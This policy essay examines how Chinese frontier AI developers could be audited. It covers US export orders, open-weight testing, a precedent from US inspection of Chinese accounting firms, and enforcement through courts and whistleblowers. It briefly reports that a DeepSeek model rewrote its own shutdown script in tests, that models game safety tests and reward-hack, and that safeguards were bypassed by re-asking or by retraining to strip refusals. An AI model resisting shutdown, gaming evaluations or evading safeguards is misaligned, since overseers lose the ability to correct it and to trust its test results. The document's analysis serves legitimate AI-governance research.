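In September 2020, five auditing organizations from France, Germany, Italy and the United States said they would no longer do labor inspections in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Western clothing companies had wanted proof that their suppliers did not use forced labor. A US government advisory that July had relayed reports that officials had detained, threatened or harassed auditors, or stopped them at the airport. Auditors sometimes had to use government translators, and workers under constant surveillance could not safely tell them the truth.

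The clothing companies wanted these audits, and suppliers had commercial reasons to accept them. This did not protect the auditors from local officials or the police, so an invitation from a Chinese AI developer might not protect its auditor either. Buyers at least learned something from the auditors' departure, whereas an auditor who stayed and reported no forced labor would have misled them.

Both cases touched on one of the most sensitive political subjects in China. Foreign-owned firms routinely inspect Chinese factories for product safety, and PwC's mainland member firm audited Evergrande for more than a decade without being accused of spying. An AI audit that Beijing had approved might be closer to this ordinary work. The danger would grow if the auditor came across something political, such as a security service using the model, and auditors can't know in advance what they will find.

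### American obstacles

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

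The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do what the demonstration showed. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The order's wording would have barred the institute's British staff from continuing that work. The administration lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

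Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The law firm also warns companies that letting a foreign national in California use controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Because the field recruits from many countries, an American audit firm might have to exclude some of its own experts from a job.

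The American order was stricter than China's draft in that it cut foreigners off even from API access, which the draft exempts. It lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic could criticize it publicly the same evening. But such an interruption would be hard to accommodate in an audit that takes months.

The American Entity List also makes cooperation between testers harder, because it restricts what people may send to the organizations on it. An American may read tests published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is listed, but may need a license to send it controlled software or technical data. Joint testing is difficult if information can flow in only one direction. Extending the restrictions to companies that listed organizations own would affect more potential partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls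 for Affiliates* (2026) puts that off until January 10, 2027.

The Shenzhen bulletin reports that the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their work with organizations on another list, which names foreign institutions the Pentagon considers a research security risk. This gives a university's lawyers a reason to advise a professor against comparing test results with a colleague in Beijing, though the instruction doesn't forbid it.

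Limited access to computing power could become another barrier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule may not affect ordinary safety tests, which need far less computing than training a model, but it might affect a Chinese auditor who wanted to repeat a large training experiment on rented foreign chips.

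The US government also keeps some of its test criteria secret. Under the executive order of June 2026, security agencies and CAISI are to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Asia Society explains that developers of these systems can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Energy Department's nuclear tests are also classified, although the department and Anthropic are sharing with other developers the method behind a filter for dangerous nuclear requests.

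Keeping the threshold secret makes sense, because publishing it could reveal what American agencies know about cyberattacks. But secrecy also prevents anyone without a clearance from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether a company fell below it.

### What anyone can check when weights are open

Open weights avoid many of these obstacles. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it called the largest open-weight system yet. Independent evaluators put it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). A tester in London or São Paulo who downloads such a model can do the following without the developer's help:

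1. Compare the file's digital fingerprint with other people's, to make sure that rival testers are examining the same model.
2. Ask it dangerous questions thousands of times. The developer can't see the questions or close the tester's account.
3. Record the activity inside the model as it answers, which the users of an ordinary chatbot can't do.
4. Retrain a copy to remove its refusals, then measure how much help it gives an attacker.

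The last step is especially important because an attacker can do the same to the same file, so an accurate estimate of an open model's danger has to assume that its refusals are gone. The developer also cannot veto what the tester publishes, whereas Anthropic could under its 2026 agreement with METR.

Testing a model with open weights can still be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. A tester would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Compressing the parameters would reduce the number of chips but might change the model's behavior. Retraining the model needs far more memory. Government institutes and well-funded laboratories can afford to buy or rent the equipment, but most universities would struggle.

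Some useful tests need little equipment. The British AI Security Institute got around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. An assessor who asked each question only once could easily miss this weakness.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI regularly tests models from the outside through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. At its launch in November 2025, the platform covered models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. The tests cover risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

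For each danger, Concordia runs two groups of tests. One measures abilities that could do harm, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The other measures safety, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request. Concordia's platform combines the two scores into a risk index. If two models score the same on knowledge of pathogens but only one reliably refuses to share that knowledge, that model gets the lower index.

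Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19 and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Both findings can be right, because better safeguards lower the index but greater abilities raise it, and abilities have been improving very quickly. The size of the August increase is harder to interpret because Concordia had just introduced a new version of the platform, and a change in the tests or the scoring could account for some of the increase.

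The index counts refusals in open models' favour, even though an attacker can remove them. An open model and a closed one with the same index may therefore pose quite different risks. For the open model, the ability score alone is a better guide to the worst case.

All testing of this kind is also becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A Singapore laboratory found that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

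### What outside testing leaves unseen

A developer's newest models are usually internal. Concordia's newsletter described Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 on September 10, 2026, and EconoTimes reported on October 22 that the weights were going public. Throughout that time, Z.ai had the model but outsiders could not fully inspect it. Z.ai's staff may also have been using a stronger model, which no test of GLM-5.3 would reveal.

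Security is just as hard to judge from a download. Nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has published, but the developer must still protect its unreleased models, users' conversations and the credentials of agents that act for customers. An outsider can't see the logs that would show whether an intruder had reached any of these. Testing a downloaded copy also can't confirm that the company's online service runs the same version with the same filters.

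Weights also reveal little about how a company makes decisions. In October 2026 Concordia's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure of success without doing its task. A tester could check how often DeepSeek's published model still does this, but only the training records would show whether DeepSeek applied its methods as described. An auditor would have to read the launch approvals and talk to the staff to learn whether ByteDance's new department can stop a launch.

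Some of the paperwork already exists. The self-assessment report for China's filing runs to more than 100 pages, according to Lawfare, but outsiders can't read it. Examining a published model, even without restrictions, is therefore a poor substitute for auditing the company. Open weights give a tester more insight into the model than AAL-1 usually does, but less into everything else.

### Are Chinese developers still releasing their best models?

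In late 2026 China's strongest models were, on the whole, available as open weights. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were among them. On October 22 an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). In Concordia's reading, the draft export controls did not mean the end of open weights. The commerce ministry had also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

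Publishing weights was never a universal practice. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models, but in 2025 it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, so a survey of open models alone would have missed it.

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep releasing open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open release brings attention, talent and investment, and helps companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Beijing gains goodwill abroad and a way to undercut expensive American models. But officials worry about powerful hacking tools that nobody can recall. They may introduce rules that vary with a model's risk, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Sensible rules of this kind would prevent the open release of the most dangerous models,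 which are also the ones that foreign testers most need to examine.

Model weights that have already been published would remain available if policy changed, because thousands of people have copies and the draft controls exempt technology that is already public. But a model stops counting as frontier once it falls more than about a year behind, so if Chinese developers stopped publishing their leading models now, outsiders would have no frontier Chinese models left to test by the end of 2027.

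## A precedent: American inspection of Chinese audit firms

The closest precedent for foreign oversight of confidential Chinese company records comes from accounting. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in other countries. China blocked these inspections for more than a decade and allowed them in 2022, after Congress threatened to force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges.

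### Why the board needed working papers

An auditor's working papers record the evidence behind its opinion. They include ledgers, lists of transactions, ownership charts and notes on how the auditor tested management's estimates. A PCAOB inspector picks some of a firm's finished audits and reads the papers to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, but does not audit the company again. Without the papers, the inspector has only the published accounts and a signed standard opinion, which doesn't show how much checking the auditor did, such as whether it visited the company's warehouses.

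By 2022 the board was inspecting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. In a May 2022 speech, YJ Fischer, then head of the international office at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the arrangement as a bargain in which a company may sell shares to the American public if its auditor accepts inspection.

### China's objections

The PCAOB had been trying to inspect mainland firms since 2007. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited access to audit papers on grounds of national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The PCAOB inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong before it lost access there too.

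Beijing worried that the papers could contain state secrets. This is more plausible for an oil company than for a coffee chain, but Fischer doubted it for both. The papers support an opinion on a company's accounts, so they should not contain secrets about national defense. A file might include a screenshot of an accounting system's settings, but not normally the software or anything that would let a reader into the company's network. Fischer said that no other country's authorities had made national security an issue.

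Chinese officials denied that they had refused outright. The CSRC's chairman said in 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving working papers to foreign regulators, and the commission said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020). But the authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before the Americans did, and on having a cooperation agreement first. Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the board's answer that it had reached agreements with more than 20 other authorities whose laws made similar demands. Asking for an agreement was therefore normal, but China was unusual in never completing one that worked. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started a pilot inspection in 2016, which failed because the Chinese authorities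 withheld or blacked out information the inspectors needed.

China did share mainland audit working papers with Hong Kong's audit regulator, which it trusted more than the American one. Its finance ministry began providing them in December 2020, and by August 2021 the Hong Kong regulator had used them to complete two investigations, according to RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement*. This suggests that Beijing cared at least as much about who read the papers as about their contents.

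### The case against the big firms' affiliates

The SEC first tried to get audit papers by punishing the auditors. In December 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four accounting firms and BDO. They had refused to hand over papers on Chinese companies that the SEC was investigating for fraud. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade handing them over and that their staff could go to prison for it.

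In January 2014 an SEC judge found that the firms had broken American law and barred the four largest from auditing US-listed companies for six months. The ban never took effect. The firms appealed, the CSRC began passing papers to the SEC, and in February 2015 the four settled for $500,000 each. The payments were small for firms of their size, and the settlement did not let the PCAOB inspect them.

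The SEC had pressured the four firms to hand over papers that only the Chinese government could release. Its threat to ban them was also awkward to carry out, because they audited most of the large Chinese companies listed in New York and worked on the Chinese operations of American multinationals. A ban would have hurt many companies that had done nothing wrong.

### Luckin Coffee and the 2020 law

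Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, listed on Nasdaq in May 2019. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report based on counts of customers and thousands of receipts from Luckin's shops. In April the company admitted that employees had invented sales. The SEC later put the fake sales at more than $300 million, and Luckin paid $180 million to settle the case.

Luckin's auditor was EY's Chinese affiliate, which the PCAOB couldn't inspect. Inspection might not have prevented the fraud, because inspectors look at a sample of finished audits, and EY had not yet signed Luckin's 2019 accounts. But the scandal gave Congress a simple example of what could go wrong. The Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without opposition that May, and it became law in December.

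Under the act, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from carrying out complete inspections. If so, the SEC lists the companies that use the affected auditors. After three consecutive years on the list, a company's shares can no longer trade in the United States. The PCAOB's finding applies to a whole jurisdiction, so Beijing couldn't satisfy the law by opening the files of a few harmless companies.

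In December 2021 the board found that it lacked adequate access in mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB (2021), the 15 firms affected had recently audited 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Without a change, the first trading bans would come in 2024.

China began making concessions before there was a deal. The PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March 2022, and in April the CSRC began helping it get documents. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* explains that Chinese regulators also proposed that month to drop a rule that Chinese officials should do most of the on-site inspection and foreign regulators should rely on their results. An American inspector could hardly have accepted that rule, since it would have meant trusting the Chinese authorities' account of Chinese auditors.

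### The terms of the August 2022 protocol

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a protocol on August 26, 2022. They never published the text, reportedly at China's request, so the terms are known only from each side's summaries. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service, Davis Polk, Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* and the CSRC's account in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022).

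| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the files | The PCAOB alone, with no Chinese input | The two sides make plans after "thorough communication and coordination" |
| How inspectors get them | They see complete papers, keep what they need and can pass it to the SEC | They work from Hong Kong and get the papers through the Chinese regulator |
| Sensitive data | No redactions, but "view only" reading of a limited set, such as personal information | Chinese data laws apply, and personal information gets special treatment |
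| Interviews | PCAOB staff question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts | Chinese officials take part and assist |

Most of this can be reconciled. An American investigator can choose the questions while a Chinese official sits in the room. But a junior accountant in Shanghai might speak less freely in front of the official, and the transcript would not show what the accountant chose to leave out.

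A ban on redactions also applies only to information that reached the auditor. Davis Polk noted that under China's draft rules, listed companies had the main responsibility for protecting sensitive information and were expected to help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained state secrets. A company could therefore keep information out of the audit file from the start, and an inspector who read the whole file would have to infer the omission from gaps.

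### The first inspections

The PCAOB tested whether the protocol was followed in practice. It considered access complete only if it alone chose what to inspect, saw full working papers and could interview everyone involved in an audit. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2022), it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022.

The board chose two firms, KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and told neither until after the signing. It initially picked five audits and later added three, for a total of eight. Two of the additions, one at each firm, were audits where the firm had done substantial work for another lead auditor. The third was added after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. To see whether the Chinese side would keep to a timetable, the inspectors asked for one batch of documents halfway through and another at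 the end, and both arrived on time.

The PCAOB says it selected audits of the kinds that China had previously blocked, including sensitive ones such as audits of large state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September that no company managed by the central government was in the first batch. Both statements may be true, since many Chinese state companies belong to provinces or cities.

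Shortly before the deal, five of the largest state-run companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, according to Intelligize's *U.S. and China Finally Have an Audit Agreement, or Do They?*. Fischer had raised this possibility in May, saying that China could withdraw companies it considered "too sensitive to comply" and let inspectors in for the rest.

On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China. According to the decision, quoted in Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB resets the clock on delisting for China based companies*, it had to do so "in the absence of any evidence" of current obstruction. That same month, Congress shortened the law's period before a trading ban from three years to two, so China would have less time to bargain if it closed the files again.

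The inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Chair Williams Praises HFCAA Upon Issuance of Inspection Reports* (2023) records that the board's chair, Erica Williams, called the rates "unacceptable". The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong. Eight audits chosen partly for their risk can't show how good Chinese auditing is in general, and the board said that its early findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries. But the inspections revealed weaknesses that nobody outside the firms and the Chinese government had been able to see before.

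### After the breakthrough

The board followed its inspections with penalties. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because more than 1,000 staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In March 2024 it punished three partners of KPMG China, according to a headline accompanying Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

The PCAOB could not inspect PwC's audits of Evergrande because Evergrande had listed in Hong Kong rather than New York. Oversight that depends on companies listing in the inspector's country misses those that don't, however large they are.

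Beijing also seems to have looked for ways to limit its exposure. Caproasia's *China Authorities Reported Giving Instructions to State-Owned Firms* (2023) describes reports from February 2023 that the authorities had told state-owned companies to use Chinese or Hong Kong auditors instead of the Big Four. A local auditor would still have to accept inspection if its client was listed in New York, so the instruction is better evidence of unease about foreign-branded firms than of an attempt to break the agreement.

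The agreement has survived so far. In late 2025 the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect against any country. The US House of Representatives voted that year to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the final law did not include the provision.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin reported that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China. Washington was also increasing its scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), so Chinese companies still can't be sure of keeping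 their listings.

### What an AI developer would lose by refusing

The PCAOB credits its success to the leverage that Congress gave it, and the timing supports this. China signed about 20 months after the act became law, following more than a decade of failed talks. But Beijing also had its own reasons to want foreign capital in 2022, after a long fall in the shares of Chinese technology companies. The threat might have worked less well in a better year, so the precedent may not show that enough pressure would also lead China to open its AI developers' files.

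An American threat of this kind would work best on Alibaba and Baidu, which develop AI models and have shares listed in the United States. Congress could make a frontier AI audit a condition of their listings, much as it did with financial inspections. But Alibaba made Hong Kong a second primary listing in 2024, so losing its New York listing would hurt it less than before. The threat would not work on Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, or on DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and has no listing.

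The United States has also used up some of its leverage by restricting American investment in Chinese AI and sales of advanced chips to China. Threatening to withhold either would put little pressure on a company that already can't get it.

Washington could instead offer to relax a restriction in return for an audit. Access to chips would be the most attractive offer, since Chinese developers don't have enough of them. However, more chips would help a developer build the more powerful systems that worry auditors. Washington would probably also have to promise not to prosecute the developer if the audit found chips obtained in breach of export controls.

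If the US government banned unaudited Chinese models, a developer that gives its model away would lose no revenue from the free copies. But it could lose customers for its paid online service and commercial licenses, and American cloud companies could stop hosting its model. That might persuade a developer with big foreign ambitions to accept an audit of the model. It's less likely to persuade one that earns its money in China to show auditors its board papers.

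The hardest case is a developer that Beijing treats as a strategic asset. In 2022, China could withdraw a few sensitive companies from New York's stock exchanges and still keep well over 100 listed there, so it gave up little by compromising. Only a handful of Chinese companies develop frontier AI. If Beijing withdrew the ones it considered too sensitive, inspectors might have no access to any of the models the audit was meant to cover.

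A threat would also need something like the jurisdiction-wide rule in the 2020 law. If only the developer that refused an audit were penalized, Beijing could shield a favored developer from audits and let the others comply. Companies such as Alibaba would have a reason to lobby for audit access if one refusal shut every Chinese AI service out of a large foreign market, but such a rule would also punish developers that had offered to cooperate.

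### What the inspectors would read

The PCAOB reviewed audits that Chinese firms had already carried out. As far as is publicly known, no outside auditor examines a Chinese AI developer as a whole. An American AI inspector in China might now find little to review beyond NetEase's test results for Zhipu. China would have to build up its own AI auditing firms before foreign inspectors could check their work.

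If such firms existed, inspecting them might be politically easier than inspecting developers. The CSRC stressed in 2022 that the inspections covered accounting firms, not the listed companies, a distinction that let it defend the agreement at home. Similarly, letting Americans read an auditor's DeepSeek file in Hong Kong would be less provocative than sending them into DeepSeek's offices.

An AI auditor's papers would be more dangerous than an accountant's, because they might contain the prompts that got a model to write working attack code, or a list of weaknesses in the developer's security. "View only" access suits a table of employees' names, which an inspector has no reason to remember, but it would be much weaker protection for an attack method short enough to memorize. Fischer could reasonably doubt that financial papers contained national security material, but that doubt would be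 harder to justify for an AI auditor's papers. American officials would probably object just as strongly if a Chinese inspector asked to see the papers on an American developer.

### Inspection without settled standards

The PCAOB also had standards for what evidence an auditor must gather, so an inspector could point to a missing test and explain why the audit file was inadequate. The board could compare the results with first inspections elsewhere because it had applied the same standards there.

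An AI inspector couldn't do this yet. Imagine that a Chinese auditor's file records that a model refused 290 of 300 dangerous requests. That is above 95 percent, so the model passes under China's filing standard. An American inspector might call the work inadequate because the auditor had never retrained a copy of the model to remove its refusals, or checked whether the model had detected that it was being tested. The auditor could answer that no agreed rule required either. China could then dismiss the criticism as political, and outsiders would have no common standard for deciding who was right.

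The access criteria are easier to copy than the accounting rules. Inspectors can tell whether they chose the file freely, saw all of it and spoke to the people who did the work, even if experts still disagree about how to test a model. The PCAOB checked these things on eight audits within four months of the signing. Two governments could run a trial of the same size on a narrow subject, such as whether auditors had properly tested the security of stored model weights. They would still have to agree beforehand on what a proper test was, but that is a much smaller job than writing a standard for all of frontier AI.

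## What gives an audit finding force: publication, whistleblowers, courts, insurers and regulators

When the PCAOB found poor work at Chinese audit firms, it could fine them, and American law could end their clients' New York listings. An AI auditor has no such powers. If it finds that managers approved a launch despite failed safety tests, the developer can still launch unless somebody else steps in.

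In Western countries, a customer, an employee, a court, an insurer or a regulator could give force to an audit finding. All of them exist in China too, but most depend more heavily on the state there.

### Publication

Publishing safety results is the easiest way to put pressure on a developer, because it needs no legal power. Customers can then compare products, and reporters can ask about bad scores.

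Chinese developers publish very few safety results for their models. The California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. The table uses the figures in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

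| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A matching result, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matching result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The count covers only published results, and companies may have run tests that they kept private. Many certainly did, since the CAC's filing requires testing the service on thousands of questions. The count also includes years when few developers anywhere published safety results, and it gives a small variant as much weight as a flagship model. If most of the 31 published results were for flagships, the share for the models people actually use would be well above 3.6 percent. But a customer who looked for published results before adopting a new model would almost never have found any.

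The nearest Western figures come from *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined 100 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. These figures can't be compared with the SemiAnalysis figure because the sample leaves out any model released without a card.

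Comparisons of companies are more useful. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts, including Zeng Yi from Beijing, graded nine developers. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. The Chinese companies scored well below these three but no worse than some Western ones. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D, as did the American company xAI, and DeepSeek got a D-, as did Mistral in France.

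Even leading AI developers do not always cooperate with outsiders who measure their transparency. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to prepare the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

Some Chinese test results are published without the model's name, so readers can't act on them. According to ChinAI, the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT didn't name the model, and it usually doesn't. By contrast, Peking University researchers named DeepSeek's R1 when they found that a short phrase about paths in a tree could make it reason without stopping, so any customer could check the result.

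DeepSeek has also reportedly carried out a frontier risk evaluation without publishing it. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute this to unnamed sources cited by the South China Morning Post and add that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep risk information confidential. If so, companies might find a rule requiring every developer to publish easier to accept than a request to publish voluntarily. The first company to volunteer bad news attracts official attention, but under a general rule it would be one of many companies publishing.

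### Promises by developers

A developer's own commitments give an auditor a standard to check against, even where the law sets none. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance within CAICT. These closely resembled promises developers from several countries had made at the Seoul AI summit that May. CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad, presented a slightly expanded version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part.

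The promises had little visible effect at first. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with published policies for severe risks, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai in mid-2026.

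DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk-management policy on December 3, 2026, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek will sort each new model into one of three tiers for each risk by comparing it with models already available.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
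|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis of the company's red lines, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, an internal record and the committee's approval |

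DeepSeek says it will test its model weights without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with a download. It also requires separate approval for the online service and for the weights. Both rules address a real weakness of open release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

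The policy came out about a week after that finding. Concordia's publicity probably didn't prompt it, because a company is unlikely to write a policy and set up a committee in a week. Concordia's influence is clearer in the policy's text, which refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

One problem is that the tiers depend on what competitors have released. If another company published a model that was very good at helping with pathogens, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1, where it would still need to pass a safety assessment but would avoid the committee.

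The committee is also internal. It has at least seven members, from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and consults outside experts when it sees a need. An auditor could usefully check whether the committee approved an L3 model before or after the launch date was fixed, but no outsider currently has a right to see the record.

Liu doubts that developers will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The record of Western developers partly supports this doubt. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Still, voluntary policies can sometimes constrain a company. Liu also reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused some internal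 training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January.

### Employees who report

Brundage and colleagues rely on whistleblowers to expose what auditors miss. In the account of Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, employees have an even larger role in China. Zhang said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that Chinese rules don't require regular attempts to break frontier models and mainly rely on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

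The Chinese state does encourage people to report violations. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who expose serious violations or major hidden dangers. Under rules from 2021, the market regulator can pay up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for a report of a major violation in areas such as food, medicines and product quality. China's generative AI rules also let users report a service that breaks the law. None of these rules was written for dangerous model capabilities, so an engineer who reported that a model had deceived its testers might struggle to identify a violation.

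Speaking in public is much riskier. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor whose warning to colleagues in a private chat group about a new illness had spread online. Li died of Covid-19 a few weeks later. The virus was already all over the world by the time the police withdrew the reprimand and apologized, following a national investigation.

Reporting a problem to the right people in the wrong order can also bring penalties. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Security researchers regard that as good practice, but China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. An engineer who found something alarming in a Chinese model would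 therefore have good reason to tell officials first and foreigners later, if at all.

AI researchers in China can nonetheless be surprisingly frank. In September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, wrote a viral blog post about joining a "cruel arms race" that would probably end Liu's own career. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, including a passage about communism that Liu breaks off for fear of the censors. But Liu criticized Anthropic and OpenAI most sharply, so the post is little evidence of what would happen to an employee who accused DeepSeek of hiding a failed test.

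American companies have a mixed record too. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. California's frontier AI law does protect certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A Californian engineer who loses a job for speaking up can sue the employer and talk to reporters about it.

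### Courts and the question of fault

Liability gives audit findings force because a company that ignores them may have to pay damages. If an auditor warns a company about a defect and the defect later hurts someone, the injured person can use the warning in court. How much the warning helps depends on what the person must prove.

Under the general rule in China's Civil Code, a victim has to show that the defendant was at fault, for example by failing to take reasonable precautions. Makers of defective products face a stricter rule and can be liable even if they were careful. The Supreme People's Court took the fault-based approach to AI in its 2026 opinion, which guides lower courts but is not a statute.

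Lower courts had already been moving this way. In a case reported in January 2026, a user sued after a chatbot gave false information about a university and then offered compensation for its mistake. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, so the ordinary fault rule applied. The court found that the developer had taken reasonable care, and it dismissed the claim.

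A developer can lose under the same rule. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The company had no proper complaints channel, didn't warn users about copyright and didn't label the pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), too little to worry a developer.

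A fault rule makes audit reports more important in one respect, because a victim may need to show what the company knew, and an audit report could show it. The victim wouldn't need to do this if developers were liable however careful they had been. The rule also gives the company a reason to commission a good audit and fix whatever the auditor finds, because it can then argue that it took reasonable care. But a report that embarrasses the company helps a victim only if the victim can get it. Chinese courts can order a company to produce a document, but the victim would have to know that the audit report existed, because China has nothing like broad American discovery, in which each side can demand large numbers of the other's files.

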